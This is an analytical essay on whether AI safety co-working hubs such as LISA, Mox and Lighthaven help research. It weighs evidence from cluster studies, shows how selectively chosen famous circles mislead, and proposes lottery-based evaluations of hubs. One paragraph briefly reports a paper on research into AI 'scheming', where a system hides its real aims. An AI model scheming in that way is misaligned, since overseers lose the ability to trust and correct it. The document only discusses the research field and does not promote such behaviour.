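Moretti reported that inventors in larger clusters produced better patents as well as more of them, judging by how often later patents cited each one. The finding about quality depended on adding 0.00001 to the citation count before taking logs, which Moretti's program did because zero has no logarithm. On that scale, the step from no citations to one is as large as the step from one to 100,000, so whether an inventor's patents received any citations at all outweighed all other differences in citations.

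When Wiebe used a method that treats the first citation like any other, the result reversed. Doubling a cluster's size was associated with about 5% fewer citations per patent. Wiebe suggests that firms in large clusters may file many minor patents for use in lawsuits.

But Wiebe may have overstated the decline, because he divides each patent's citations among its inventors. Teams are larger in large clusters, so each inventor's share would shrink even if the patents were just as good. In one of his comparisons, leaving the citations undivided changes the elasticity from −0.061 to −0.023, which is not clearly different from zero. A safer conclusion is that patents from larger clusters are no better than others. Top inventors in large clusters still collect more citations in total, because they have more patents.

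The Jussieu study has more encouraging evidence. Among laboratories that did write papers together, Catalini found that sharing a building made a paper about 1.36 times as likely to be in the most cited quarter. Papers in the least cited quarter also seem to have become more common, and those in between rarer. The pattern reversed after two laboratories were separated. Catalini attributes this to working together being easier when a partner is down the hall, so that people pursue weak ideas they would otherwise have dropped and put more effort into good ones.

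This is direct evidence that closeness can widen the spread of results, though reaching the most cited quarter falls far short of a breakthrough. The data leave out projects that never led to a paper, so they show the best results more fully than the worst. The gain in highly cited papers came mainly from laboratories that had worked on different subjects, and Catalini calls that part of the evidence only suggestive. The gain may also come more from having new neighbours than from closeness itself, since laboratories that have just met have ideas to exchange that they may eventually run out of.

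## How far the history supports building AI safety hubs

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) is a non-profit that gives office space to AI safety organisations, training programmes and independent researchers. In late 2026 it agreed to rent 82,000 square feet on six floors of a new building in King's Cross, and expects to move in during 2027. LISA's chief executive, Krzysztof Bar, gave a practical reason for the move, saying that the field is growing fast in Britain and that LISA "has already outgrown its current space" (quoted in La Vie Zine, *AI Safety Nonprofit Takes 82K SF At BlackRock's King's Cross Campus*, 2026).

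Most people who argue about AI safety hubs now talk about hiring, rent and who is able to move. Their arguments don't depend on the history of circles like the Inklings.

### What people argue about now

*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* observes that most people in AI safety are based in a few cities, mainly San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington. It proposes co-working spaces in other cities with many technical workers, such as Seattle and Montreal. Mid-career people with settled lives often can't move to California the way new graduates can, so the field loses them. A local hub could help them find work nearby and meet people already in the field. It could also house new organisations while they grow, and remote workers might get more done there than at home.

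The post also gives four arguments against its proposal. Anyone able to run a hub well could be doing other valuable work. A city with no AI safety researchers has nobody to fill a hub, though without a hub it may never attract any. Hubs are expensive. And researchers may gain so much from being in one place that drawing them away from the Bay Area, Washington or London would do more harm than good. This last argument depends on research into clusters, such as the patent study that Moretti and Wiebe disagree about.

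Concentration makes hiring easier. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been selecting people for a new team, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that considering someone familiar is "so much easier" than vetting a stranger. But the article, from late 2025, mostly warns against insularity. Funders and researchers live and work in the same few buildings, and many are close friends or partners of people at the AI companies. The article argues that people in such a bubble may mistake groupthink for truth, and that a few ideas can come to dominate. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* gives the same danger as a reason to have more hubs, since British and Californian researchers already have different priorities and argue about them.

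Mox, a hub in San Francisco, comes closest to the network theory. In a 2026 appeal for donations, Mox says it plans to provide offices, event space and "a high density of collegial interactions" to people it admires. The appeal cites no famous circles, but readers who know of several may find the phrase about collegial interactions more convincing.

| Argument | What it favours | What it depends on |
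|---|---|---|
| Hiring is faster among people who know one another | Concentration | How well such hires turn out |
| People with settled lives could join the field without moving | More hubs | How many such people there are |
| Newcomers and founders would meet useful contacts | Any hub | What the meetings lead to |
| Researchers produce more near other researchers | Concentration | Studies of clusters |
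| Researchers in one place come to think alike | More hubs, or none | How varied the field's work is |
| Close circles produce great ideas | Small, close groups | Mainly famous circles |

Only the last argument needs the history. But it is also the only one that gives funders a reason to expect breakthroughs, so it could easily lead them to spend more than the other arguments would justify.

### How much five famous circles should change someone's mind

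Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that close contact makes breakthroughs more likely, and then reads about five famous circles. Each story seems twice as likely to be true if close contact helps as if it does nothing. Under Bayes' rule, the reader should double the odds for each independent story. Odds of 1 to 1 become 2 to 1 after the first and 32 to 1 after the fifth, which is a probability of about 97%.

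A ratio of 2 to 1 could be right if someone had drawn the five cases at random from all breakthroughs. Suppose 40% of comparable groups were close-knit. Close-knit groups should then produce 40% of the breakthroughs if closeness does nothing, and perhaps 80% if it helps. A random breakthrough from a close-knit group would count 2 to 1 in favour of closeness (0.8 ÷ 0.4), but one from a loose group would count 3 to 1 against it (0.6 ÷ 0.2). Two loose groups among the five would therefore be enough to cancel the other three.

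A list of famous circles cannot include a loose group, because the writer picked the cases for being both famous and close-knit. The reader learns only that somebody looked for five such circles and found them. That search would nearly always succeed. Say it had a 95% chance of succeeding if closeness helps and a 90% chance if it does nothing. The whole list then multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06:

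| How the five cases were chosen | Close groups among them | Odds multiplied by | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all breakthroughs | 5 | 32 | 97% |
| At random from all breakthroughs | 4 | 5.3 | 84% |
| At random from all breakthroughs | 3 | 0.89 | 47% |
| For being famous and close-knit | 5 | 1.06 | 51% |

These probabilities are illustrative, and someone could reasonably dispute the 90%. If famous close circles would be hard to find unless closeness helped, the figure might be 50%, and the list would then raise confidence to 66%. But clubs were so common in Hanoverian England that many famous people would have belonged to a close one even if it did nothing for their work.

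A weak list is not evidence against hubs either. It should raise a reader's confidence in them only slightly, for example from 80% to 81% or from 20% to 21%.

A larger ratio would require a better way of choosing cases. A researcher could take every breakthrough in a field from a list made for another purpose, then find out how close-knit each group had been. The ratio would also depend on how common close-knit groups are. If 95% of comparable groups were close-knit, even five randomly chosen breakthroughs that all came from close-knit groups could raise confidence only to 56%, because any five groups would probably all be close-knit.

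A full census of clubs would provide much stronger evidence. Suppose it showed that half of all clubs were dense, but eight of the ten successful ones were. That result is about seven times as likely if dense clubs account for 80% of successes as it is if density makes no difference, so it would raise confidence that dense clubs succeed more often from 50% to 87%. A case for building new dense clubs would also need evidence that density causes success.

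The cases must also be independent, and different lists of famous circles often include the same circles. Modern hubs are not always independent either. Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit that runs the Lighthaven campus in Berkeley, says it created an office format that "heavily influenced Constellation and FAR Labs", two other Berkeley hubs. If all three do well, that is closer to one success for a shared design than to three separate successes.

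### Friends and tenants

Someone could be sure that the famous circles helped their members and still doubt that a hub would do the same. If there is a one in three chance that the effect carries over, 97% confidence that the circles helped gives only 32% confidence that a hub will help in the same way. For the reader who went from 50% to 51%, the figure stays at about 17%.

The Impressionists chose one another and met at a café in the evenings, whereas a hub rents space, employs staff and takes applications. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of £1,268,000 to LISA in March 2025 (Open Philanthropy, *London Initiative for Safe AI*, 2025). Mox spends about $130,000 a month, earns about $100,000 and relies on donors for the difference.

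Friendships can form in a paid-for space, but people often don't stay in a hub for long. *Lighthaven DC*, a study of whether Washington could support a campus like Lighthaven, explains that people leave co-working spaces when a larger organisation hires them, when their project fails, or when it succeeds and outgrows the space. Monet and Renoir had known each other for several years before they painted side by side in 1869, and the circles Farrell studied often lasted ten or twenty years. Two researchers at a hub could keep working together after one left, but they would first need enough time to become close.

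A hub-builder could reply that a hub is meant to be like Gleyre's studio, where the painters met, and not like the circle they formed afterwards. Gleyre ran the studio to teach painting, and the friendships were a by-product. This is a good reply, but it reduces the hub to a place for introductions. Nobody has counted the Paris studios whose students met and produced nothing new, so we don't know how often such introductions lead to new work.

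A one-day event can also introduce people, and it costs less than a hub because it needs a venue only for the day. After one such event in San Francisco, 56% of those who gave feedback said they had new leads or connections, according to the *AI Safety Career Fair and Builders Summit SF Retrospective*. They consistently rated the unstructured parts of the day above the talks and workshops. These figures come from the organisers' own survey and don't show how many of the leads proved useful.

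People who enjoy such an event may also expect too much from living nearby. *Do you love Berkeley, or do you just love Lighthaven conferences?* describes a man, a composite of several real people, who loves a weekend at Lighthaven and moves to Berkeley, only to find that half of his new friends live in other cities and the rest are often busy. The post concludes that "the active ingredient isn't the venue, it's the people". One reader disagreed, having moved from New York to Berkeley and found much more of what had first drawn them to the community. They had also heard of others who took years to settle in, particularly if they had not come for a job in the field.

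### Whether AI safety has outgrown scenius

Issa Rice believes that AI safety had many features of a scenius until about 2013, when almost everyone in it was a volunteer, and that it later became professional and prestigious (*Is AI safety no longer a scenius?*, Issawiki, 2021). Rice quotes the scientist Michael Nielsen, who says that a field that is fun with 50 people may become overcrowded with 5,000. He says people then feel more competition, even if there is more money for each of them, and become "less helpful, and less willing to share".

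Rice may be right that the mood changed, but the early field is itself an example of scenius chosen in hindsight. People look back at those volunteers because AI safety later became important. Other small groups of volunteers were presumably just as friendly and devoted, but their subjects came to nothing and people don't look back at them.

The change in scale is easier to establish. In early 2026 Mox had 183 active members, or 16,653 possible pairs. If each member is in regular contact with ten others, about 5% of those pairs are connected, a density of 0.05, which is close to that of Broadway as a whole. To match the eight-person circle's density of 0.75, each member would need regular contact with about 137 others. LISA's new floors could hold roughly 600 desks if it used space as Mox does, and that density would be even harder to reach with so many people.

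So a hub could contain many circles, though it cannot be one itself. Rice similarly suggests that people might start a small sub-field within AI safety and make that their scenius. An organiser who took this seriously would care less about the building's size than about whether groups of five or ten people in it had the time and privacy to argue. Austin of Manifund, the non-profit that started Mox, suspected in 2025 that private offices might work better than open co-working (*Fundraising for Mox coworking and events in SF*).

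There is also evidence from AI safety that people can learn the field without meeting. Lightcone Infrastructure says that in 2017 newcomers depended mainly on personal conversations with a few core researchers. It set up the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research discussion, partly to change this, and by 2020 it thought many people could get started with 20 to 30 hours of reading. Lightcone Infrastructure is judging its own work here, though it quotes Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who thought the forum had improved the field's teaching materials from 0.1 to 3 out of 10. Like the Hungarian school journal, the forum seems to have spread a skill among people who didn't need to meet, though doing the best work in a field may take more than reading.

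### Rivals and allies

Collins and *Game Changer* both suggest that new ideas come from contact between groups that think differently. Members of an AI safety hub may agree on too much for this to happen. Mox, for example, looks for people who "agree that transformative AI is on the horizon", have a strong view of what a good future would be, and are working on a project that credibly advances it.

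This doesn't make Mox a sect, since Mox says it has no single thesis about AI safety, and its guests and members range from a group working on animal welfare to one building a "preschool for robots". People who agree that AI may be dangerous can disagree completely about what to do. Farrell's circles also depended on a shared vision, so the history does not show that a group needs deep disagreement.

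Transformer gives more specific examples from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the internal parts of an AI model do. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed the surge to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Researchers who study language processing have also complained that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods.

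Transformer also quotes a paper on research into "scheming", in which an AI system hides its real aims. The paper compares this work to studies of ape language 50 years ago, when committed researchers read too much into the animals' behaviour. It warns of groupthink because a small, overlapping set of authors, who already expected very powerful AI soon, wrote most of the papers that report scheming.

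None of this proves that sharing buildings caused the problem. Researchers in many cities could follow the same fashion if one funder paid them all, and Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. Research groups can also move away from the fashion, as Google DeepMind did in 2025 when it pulled back from some of its interpretability work. But a new hub would add little variety if it drew its members and money from the same sources as the old ones. The argument that more hubs bring more perspectives is strongest for cities whose researchers have different training and funders from those in existing hubs.

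### Results that have to come soon

Collins judges ideas by how long they last, and it can take a century to find that out, as it did with Spinoza. AI safety researchers can't wait that long, because many of them expect AI to transform or seriously disrupt the world within a decade, according to Transformer. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI are "like three years in the rest of the world".

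Even if the histories are right about how circles produce lasting ideas, the process might be too slow to help AI safety. New partnerships at Jussieu took years to show up, and although AI experiments are quicker than laboratory science, faster experiments don't make two people trust each other sooner. If a hub has only a few years to be useful, getting a capable person into a job this spring may be worth more than a friendship that could lead to good work in ten years.

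### Whether a bad result would do harm

If close circles widen the spread of results, as they may, the cost to AI safety depends on what happens to the failures.

If outsiders catch an unsound safety method before anyone uses it, the failure costs a few salaries and some rent. A funder should then welcome a wide spread in the quality of results, as a publisher might. If nobody catches it, an AI company may rely on the method and release a system it would otherwise have held back. Transformer gives reasons to think checking is weak. Many researchers post their work online without waiting for peer review, and some publish mainly on LessWrong, a forum that Lightcone Infrastructure runs. When the AI professor David Krueger asked people outside universities why they did not publish in traditional venues, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

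Outside review is slow and often poor, and a determined critic on a forum may find a mistake faster than a referee. But critics who share the author's assumptions tend to miss the same mistakes the author does. A wide spread of results could therefore do harm in AI safety, though it would do less if hubs regularly paid sceptical outsiders to attack their members' work.

Influence can also do harm. In an appeal for donations for 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure offers as evidence that LessWrong matters that the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies has "clearly been heavily influenced by ideas from LessWrong". Someone who thinks those companies are taking terrible risks could see that influence as a disaster if it helped persuade their leaders to build advanced AI, though it is very hard to know what they would have done otherwise. Elsewhere in the appeal, Lightcone acknowledges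 similar doubt about *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the arrival of very powerful AI that it helped to present. It guesses that the attention did good but says this is "certainly not obvious".

A hub that made everyone think alike could also be dangerous. Suppose ten teams each have a 10% chance of noticing a serious flaw in a popular safety method. If their chances are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one team notices it (1 − 0.9^10). If the teams reason so similarly that they all notice it or all miss it, the chance is 10%. Each team is equally able in both cases, so a visitor to just one team wouldn't see the problem.

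### The field's stories about its own growth

People in AI safety also tell success stories about the field itself. Acelas (2025) tries to "reverse engineer" how AI safety recruited so many people in *How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?*, in the hope of repeating it for other challenges that AI will bring. In this account, writers first made the case for the subject, and early practitioners then built organisations, skills and contacts. When AI began to attract wide attention in about 2022, a community was ready to train the people who wanted to join.

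Acelas calls this explanation naive and asks readers what it leaves out. It mainly lacks a comparison with other movements that had founding texts, devoted early members and training courses but never got a surge of interest. AI safety got its surge largely because AI improved, which recruiters for other causes can't bring about. A better test would take every cause for which effective altruists set up courses and fellowships and check which ones grew. Acelas also measures success by how many people the field recruited and put to work, but a field can recruit well without making AI safer.

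Lightcone's appeal has a similar gap. It argues that LessWrong pays attention to the right things, citing the forum's early interest in AI, deep learning, cryptocurrency, the replication crisis in science, the COVID pandemic and prediction markets. Those six successes are impressive, but the appeal doesn't say how many other subjects the forum took up with equal enthusiasm. The list would be the same whether the forum had taken up 12 subjects, half of which turned out to matter, or 120, of which only one in twenty did. Lightcone concedes that being early "isn't an amazing proxy" for good judgement.

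Hubs collect praise from people who did well in them. In LISA's *Testimonials Visiting Researchers*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says that two researchers he supervised used LISA as their office and "did fantastic work". Both had come through MATS, a training programme whose admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. People who can get into MATS would probably do good work in many offices. To learn what LISA added, someone would have to compare these researchers with similar MATS researchers who worked elsewhere.

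The Bay Area's success in AI safety has several possible causes. Ruby writes in *The SF Bay Area* that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first AI safety organisations, moved there in February 2005. OpenAI and Anthropic later grew in the same region and brought jobs and money for safety researchers, so the field might have flourished there even if its early members had rarely met.

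Unusually, Austin listed failures before asking for money. Constellation, Lighthaven and FAR Labs inspired Mox, but he also named the Lightcone Offices, Atlantis, Solaris AI and, "if you squint", Wytham Abbey as spaces that had failed or were failing. He was not sure that Constellation was doing well either, and worried that co-working might harm concentration or encourage groupthink. A donor can learn more from this list than from the three successes alone, but seven spaces are too few to give a success rate, and a space can close for lack of money after helping its members a great deal.

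### The hub-builders' best reply

Someone who runs a hub could accept all of this and carry on, because the decision to open it may never have depended on the famous circles. Researchers need desks, visitors need somewhere to work, and event organisers need rooms, however weak the evidence from those circles is.

*Lighthaven DC*, the Washington proposal, estimates that the local community already spends an average of more than $50,000 a month on co-working and event space, or at least $600,000 a year. The plan calls for a building of about 12,000 square feet, perhaps a former church. Good commercial property in the city costs up to $750 a square foot, so the building could cost up to $9 million. At the 5% rate Lighthaven pays on its mortgage, interest on $9 million would be $450,000 a year.

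Staff, repairs and renovation would add a good deal to the cost. Lighthaven's lender is a philanthropist, so a bank might charge more interest. The plan could also fail if too few people book the venue. But a donor can check each of these points without deciding what caused the Renaissance in Florence.

A hub could also justify its funding with a modest benefit. Mox's donors cover about $30,000 a month, or roughly $2,000 a year for each of its 183 members. If employing a researcher costs $150,000 a year, a 1.3% gain in each member's productivity would be worth as much as the donations. If only the 50 to 80 people who come in on a typical day benefit, the gain would have to be about 3.7%. Research on working near others has not shown that sharing a space raises productivity even this much, but it hasn't ruled it out. Members and tenants pay most of Mox's costs, which suggests that they find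 the space useful, though they may be paying partly for pleasant company.

The reply is sound, but it supports some hubs better than others. A larger building in London would not reach people who cannot leave Seattle. A new hub in Seattle may not help much if the aim is quick hiring among people who already know one another. If researchers only need somewhere to sit, an ordinary office might do. Mox's staff raise this in their planning notes for 2026, where they ask how much value they add over WeWork, a company that rents out shared offices.

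The practical case also limits what a hub-builder can promise. Savings on rent, easier introductions and a small rise in output may justify Mox's present subsidy. They would not justify asking donors for ten times as much. A hub-builder would have to claim that the next great idea in AI safety will come from the building, which would again mean using the famous circles as evidence.

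## How a hub could be tested while it runs

The Lightcone Offices in Berkeley, one of the failed spaces on Austin's list, gave desks and meals to people working on AI safety and related causes from August 2021 until the offices closed in March 2023. Lightcone published its staff's messages about the closure in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023). The messages are unusually frank, and they show how hard it is to judge a hub if nobody planned to measure its effects.

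### The Lightcone Offices

Rent came to about $70,000 a month, food and drink to $35,000 and contractors to $5,000. Staff time added roughly $75,000 a year. The total was about $116,000 a month, or more than $2 million over the life of the offices. Lightcone thinks it paid about one and a half times the rent it needed to. It had started in a WeWork to find out quickly whether people wanted an office, then kept the flexible lease while it looked for a permanent home.

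Lightcone measured only attendance. Keycards recorded how many members came in each week, and staff guessed that guests raised the total by 30 to 50%. Staff estimated that 500 to 600 people used the offices altogether.

The rest of the evidence is impressionistic. Ben Pace, who helped run the offices, thought few new projects had come from collaborations there, "other than between people who already had a long history". He also felt members had not invested much in one another, though he named exceptions, including a series of maths talks.

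His remark is discouraging for anyone who hopes a hub will introduce people, but it is hard to interpret. He did not say how many projects there were. New partnerships at Jussieu took at least two years to appear, and the offices were open for only about 19 months. Even a few projects between strangers would count in the offices' favour if those people would otherwise have started none.

Shortly before the offices closed, Pace held interviews of about 45 minutes each with the leaders of three organisations based there and with 13 other people. He learned of "a number of positive effects that I wasn't aware of", but did not list them. People who are about to lose their workspace have a reason to praise it. Still, he might have learned of these benefits much earlier if he had held the same interviews every six months.

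Lightcone closed the offices less because of low output than because its leader, Oliver Habryka, had come to doubt that the wider community around AI safety and effective altruism was broadly on track. His belief that the offices were valuable had rested on that assumption, which he doubted especially after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the community's largest donors. He thought the community had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and feared that it had sped up the technology it worried about. He also regretted giving in to social pressure to keep out interesting people who were slightly awkward.

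Counting papers or jobs could not have settled Habryka's main doubt, because a hub may count every member who gets a job at Anthropic as a success, while he feared that such jobs were harmful.

Lightcone later opened Lighthaven, which mostly hosts conferences and short programmes. Lightcone says Lighthaven has 10 to 20 permanent residents, including its own staff, whereas more than 100 people had roughly permanent access to the old offices. Lighthaven also charges for most things and draws more people from neighbouring communities. The team still believed in meeting in person but changed the format. At a venue, staff can try something different at the next event, whereas Pace had found an office hard to experiment with because it commits the staff to serving the same people for a long time.

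### What hubs, fellowships and funders have published

Charging for Lighthaven gave Lightcone Infrastructure a way to estimate the venue's value. It asked some organisers for the most they would pay to hold their event there rather than at their next-best venue, then set the price halfway between that figure and its own extra cost of hosting the event. On average, organisers put the value at twice that extra cost. An event that cost an extra $10,000 to host would thus be worth $20,000 and bring in $15,000, so the value is 1.33 times the revenue. Lightcone applied this ratio to about $3.1 million of event revenue in 2025 and estimated a value of $4.1 million, compared with expenses of about $3.6 million.

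This estimate does compare the venue with the next-best one, though the comparison depends on what organisers imagine. They also had a reason to answer low, since a higher answer meant a higher price. But the estimate measures what the venue is worth to people who run events, and a popular event may do nothing for research.

Open Philanthropy surveyed people in the field in 2020 and 2023, and got about 200 and 350 responses. It invited many of the people it thought were doing the most promising work and asked what had helped them. In 2023 about 125 of them put 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, among their four most important influences, and about 15 named Lightcone Infrastructure's work other than LessWrong. This is retrospective selection, because someone who spent a year at a hub and then gave up on the field would be unlikely to get an invitation. In a comment reprinted by Lightcone,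 Eli Rose, who worked on the funder's grants to it, acknowledges that the respondents were selected for having benefited and doubts that the surveys captured harm well.

The funder publishes less about individual hubs. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI London coworking space* announces £640,000 over two years for LISA's space and includes no evaluation. In LISA's own *Testimonials Individual Researchers*, one researcher says they had never felt more productive at any other office, but adds that this was "due to circumstances as well as LISA". In LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, one organisation says it met its first full-time research hire in the office. These comments at least suggest what an evaluation could measure.

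Fellowships publish more figures. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), the evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters checked what 17 AI safety fellowships, courses and similar programmes had made public:

| What the programme publishes | Programmes, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost of each outcome | 1 |
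| The response rate of its outcome survey | 2 |
| Caveats beside its main figure | 2 |

In a typical example, *Astra fellowship apply by May 3rd* reports that 80% of the first fellows at Constellation's Astra programme went on to full-time jobs in AI safety. The programme helped its fellows a great deal if 30% of similar people would have found such jobs anyway, but very little if 75% would have.

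MATS is more open than most. In its 2024 analysis, 10% of the alumni who replied said MATS had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer a later survey, which had 123 replies, and that respondents' views are not "a controlled estimate". Thomas-Walters points to another MATS finding, that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might well have entered the field without MATS.

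In reply to the audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times but never published the results.

### Setting up a test

Before anyone arrives, a hub should publish a list of what it will count as success. Thomas-Walters proposes full-time work in AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a second measure, and outsiders can check both. A hub that hopes for better ideas also needs to measure quality. It could ask everyone for their best piece of work and have outside researchers score it without knowing who had a desk at the hub. Habryka's doubts are a reason to record possible harm too, such as how many people go on to make AI systems more capable.

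The second task is to keep records of every applicant and project, including abandoned ones. For each project, staff would note who started it, how long they had known one another, where they met and what came of it. With such records, Pace could have checked his impression in an afternoon.

A hub could also fill some of its places by lottery. Suppose it has 60 places and 200 applicants. It admits the 40 it likes best, turns down the bottom 120, and draws 20 names at random from the 40 in between. Luck alone decides which of those 40 get in, so sorting cannot explain a later difference between the lottery's winners and losers. A lottery for short stays would be an easy way to start. According to FAR.AI's *Programs* page, FAR.Labs hosts visitors free for up to four weeks.

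A hub that refuses to hold a lottery can still compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. In a regression discontinuity design, researchers plot later success against the application score and look for a jump at the cut-off. If the cut-off is 70, for example, and people who scored 69 and 70 are about equally able, a difference in their later success probably comes from admission. The comparison fails if staff make exceptions for promising people just below the line. Thomas-Walters also warns that applicants gave their data for a different purpose, so the programme needs their consent or another legal basis to use it.

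The hub then has to follow the people it turned away, and losing track of some of them can bring survivorship bias back. Suppose 65% of the lottery's winners still work in AI safety after 18 months, compared with 50% of the losers. If every loser still in the field answers a survey but only half of those who left do, 67% of the losers' replies will come from people in the field, and the hub's real advantage won't show up in the results. Public career profiles can fill many of the gaps, and one reader of the audit suggested paying rejected applicants $50 to reply.

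Some applicants who lose the draw will get in later. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of about 2,200 applicants to its summer 2026 cohort had applied before. Researchers should group everyone by the result of their original draw, because leaving out successful reapplicants would remove the most persistent losers. If a fifth of the losers eventually got the full benefit, a true difference of 15 percentage points would be measured as 12.

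A difference in jobs can also mislead if winners take jobs that losers would have had. Suppose there are 100 winners, 100 losers and only 100 jobs. If the hub's reputation helps winners get 60 of the jobs, leaving 40 for losers, the lottery will show a gain of 20 percentage points, although the field has no more researchers than before. Thomas-Walters recommends asking employers whom they would have hired otherwise. The quality score would also help, since one person's good paper doesn't usually prevent another's.

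### How many people a test needs

Researchers commonly plan for 80% power at the 5% level. This means that they have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the size they planned for, and only a 5% chance of seeing an effect where there is none. For a score, the number of people needed in each group is about:

15.7 ÷ (difference in standard deviations)²

A difference of 0.3 standard deviations would move an average researcher from the middle of the field to about the 62nd percentile. Detecting it takes 15.7 ÷ 0.09, or about 175 people in each group. A similar formula covers outcomes that either happen or don't:

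| Outcome | Without the hub | With the hub | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of best work | Average | 0.3 standard deviations higher | 175 |
| Working in AI safety after 18 months | 50% | 65% | 170 |
| Work in the field's top tenth | 10% | 15% | 680 |
| A breakthrough | 1% | 2% | 2,300 |

The hub with 20 winners and 20 losers in each draw would need nine draws to reach 175 people in each group. It would need fewer if researchers also scored everyone's earlier work, because they could then adjust for differences that existed before the draw. If earlier and later scores had a correlation of 0.7, five draws would be enough, since each group would need only 89 people. Detecting a doubling of breakthroughs would take more than a hundred draws.

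A hub's test would also be unable to detect small gains. A productivity gain of about 1.3% per member would justify the donations Mox receives. If the standard deviation of researchers' output is half its average, that gain is 0.026 standard deviations, and detecting it would take about 23,000 people in each group. Finding no effect therefore wouldn't prove that a hub is a waste of money, but it would be some evidence against the large effects that stories of famous circles lead people to expect.

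### Assigning desks at random

A hub can also randomly assign seats to the people it has already admitted. This tests whether contact between members matters, but it cannot show whether the hub is better than no hub.

A hub with 100 members in ten rooms of ten has 4,950 pairs of members, of which 450 share a room. If pairs of researchers behaved like the laboratories that came to share a building at Jussieu, those 450 pairs would write about nine joint papers a year instead of two. One hub would have a good chance of detecting a gap that large, though the gap might take two years to appear. The hub should separately count pairs who had worked together before, since the aim is to learn what happens between strangers.

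Each person belongs to many pairs, so the pairs are not independent and ordinary significance tests would exaggerate the evidence. Shuffling the seating plan thousands of times by computer avoids this problem. If room-mates in the shuffled plans rarely have as many joint papers as room-mates in the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. Rooms or corridors are sensible units, because the start-ups that Roche and colleagues studied copied only neighbours within about 20 metres.

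Assigning desks at random could also test Austin's suspicion that private offices work better than open co-working. This takes more people because members who share a room affect one another. With rooms of ten and a correlation of 0.05 between room-mates' results, each group needs 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 times as many members, or about 250 instead of 175.

### What needs several hubs

One hub can find out what it costs per active member, which projects began there and whether room-mates start working together. Over several years it might also detect a large effect on careers. If nine hubs held the same draw in the same season, together they could have 180 people in each group.

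The hubs would all have to define success the same way, and the combined result would not show which hub did best. But it would be better evidence about hubs in general than a result from one building, which might depend on an unusually good manager. According to Thomas-Walters, Coefficient Giving has said it is considering a project to help set clearer standards for the career programmes it funds. A funder that supports several hubs could also make shared records a condition of its grants.

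Large fellowships could gather enough people for a test sooner. MATS takes about 120 fellows at a time. If it filled half of those places by lottery from 120 borderline applicants, three cohorts would give 180 winners and 180 losers. But fellows also get a mentor and a stipend, so this would test the effect of the whole program. A fellowship could test what an office adds by assigning desks by lottery among fellows who want one.

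Even a test that pooled people from several hubs would probably be too small to detect an effect on breakthroughs. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* advertises more than 300 weekly visitors to its Berkeley centre. The test would need more than seven times that number in the admitted group and as many again in the group not admitted.

### The cost in goodwill

Kidd objects that MATS has only a few years before very powerful AI arrives, so choosing slightly weaker fellows now could do great damage. Mentors may resent working with someone picked by lottery, and an applicant rejected by lottery may feel worse treated than one rejected on merit.

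A lottery among borderline applicants answers much of this, because the hub still admits everyone it is sure about. Scores near the line also carry little information. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior AI safety researchers early on and again later. The average rating barely moved, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. If ratings are that unstable, a half-point gap is a weak reason to prefer one applicant to another.

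The objection is stronger where a hub has room for everyone who meets its standard, because a lottery would leave desks empty to create a comparison group. It would be kinder to compare applicants who just met the standard with those who just missed it. Alternatively, two hubs with different layouts could assign applicants between them at random, so that nobody lost a place. Drawing lots for desks also loses little goodwill, provided that teams who already work together can stay together.

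### Effects that are rare and late

A lottery among borderline applicants estimates only how much the hub helps those applicants. People who run a hub may object that they run it for the two or three members who will do something extraordinary, and that such people are never borderline. The lottery could miss a large benefit to the strongest members, though they are also the people most likely to succeed without a hub.

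But extraordinary people are hard to identify in advance. Of the 60 junior researchers, the two who turned out strongest had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". These are only two cases, but they suggest that some future stars would be in the draw. The share of people whose work reaches the top tenth is also a useful substitute for breakthroughs, since a test using it needs 680 people in each group instead of 2,300. It would be a poor substitute if the greatest work comes about differently from merely excellent work.

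Waiting is a drawback if AI is about to change everything, and a lottery held in 2027 could not produce results on jobs until at least the middle of 2028. Studying past applicants would be faster. Thomas-Walters found that all 17 programmes already hold applicants' scores and contact details. The 18 months have passed for anyone they accepted or turned down before June 2025.
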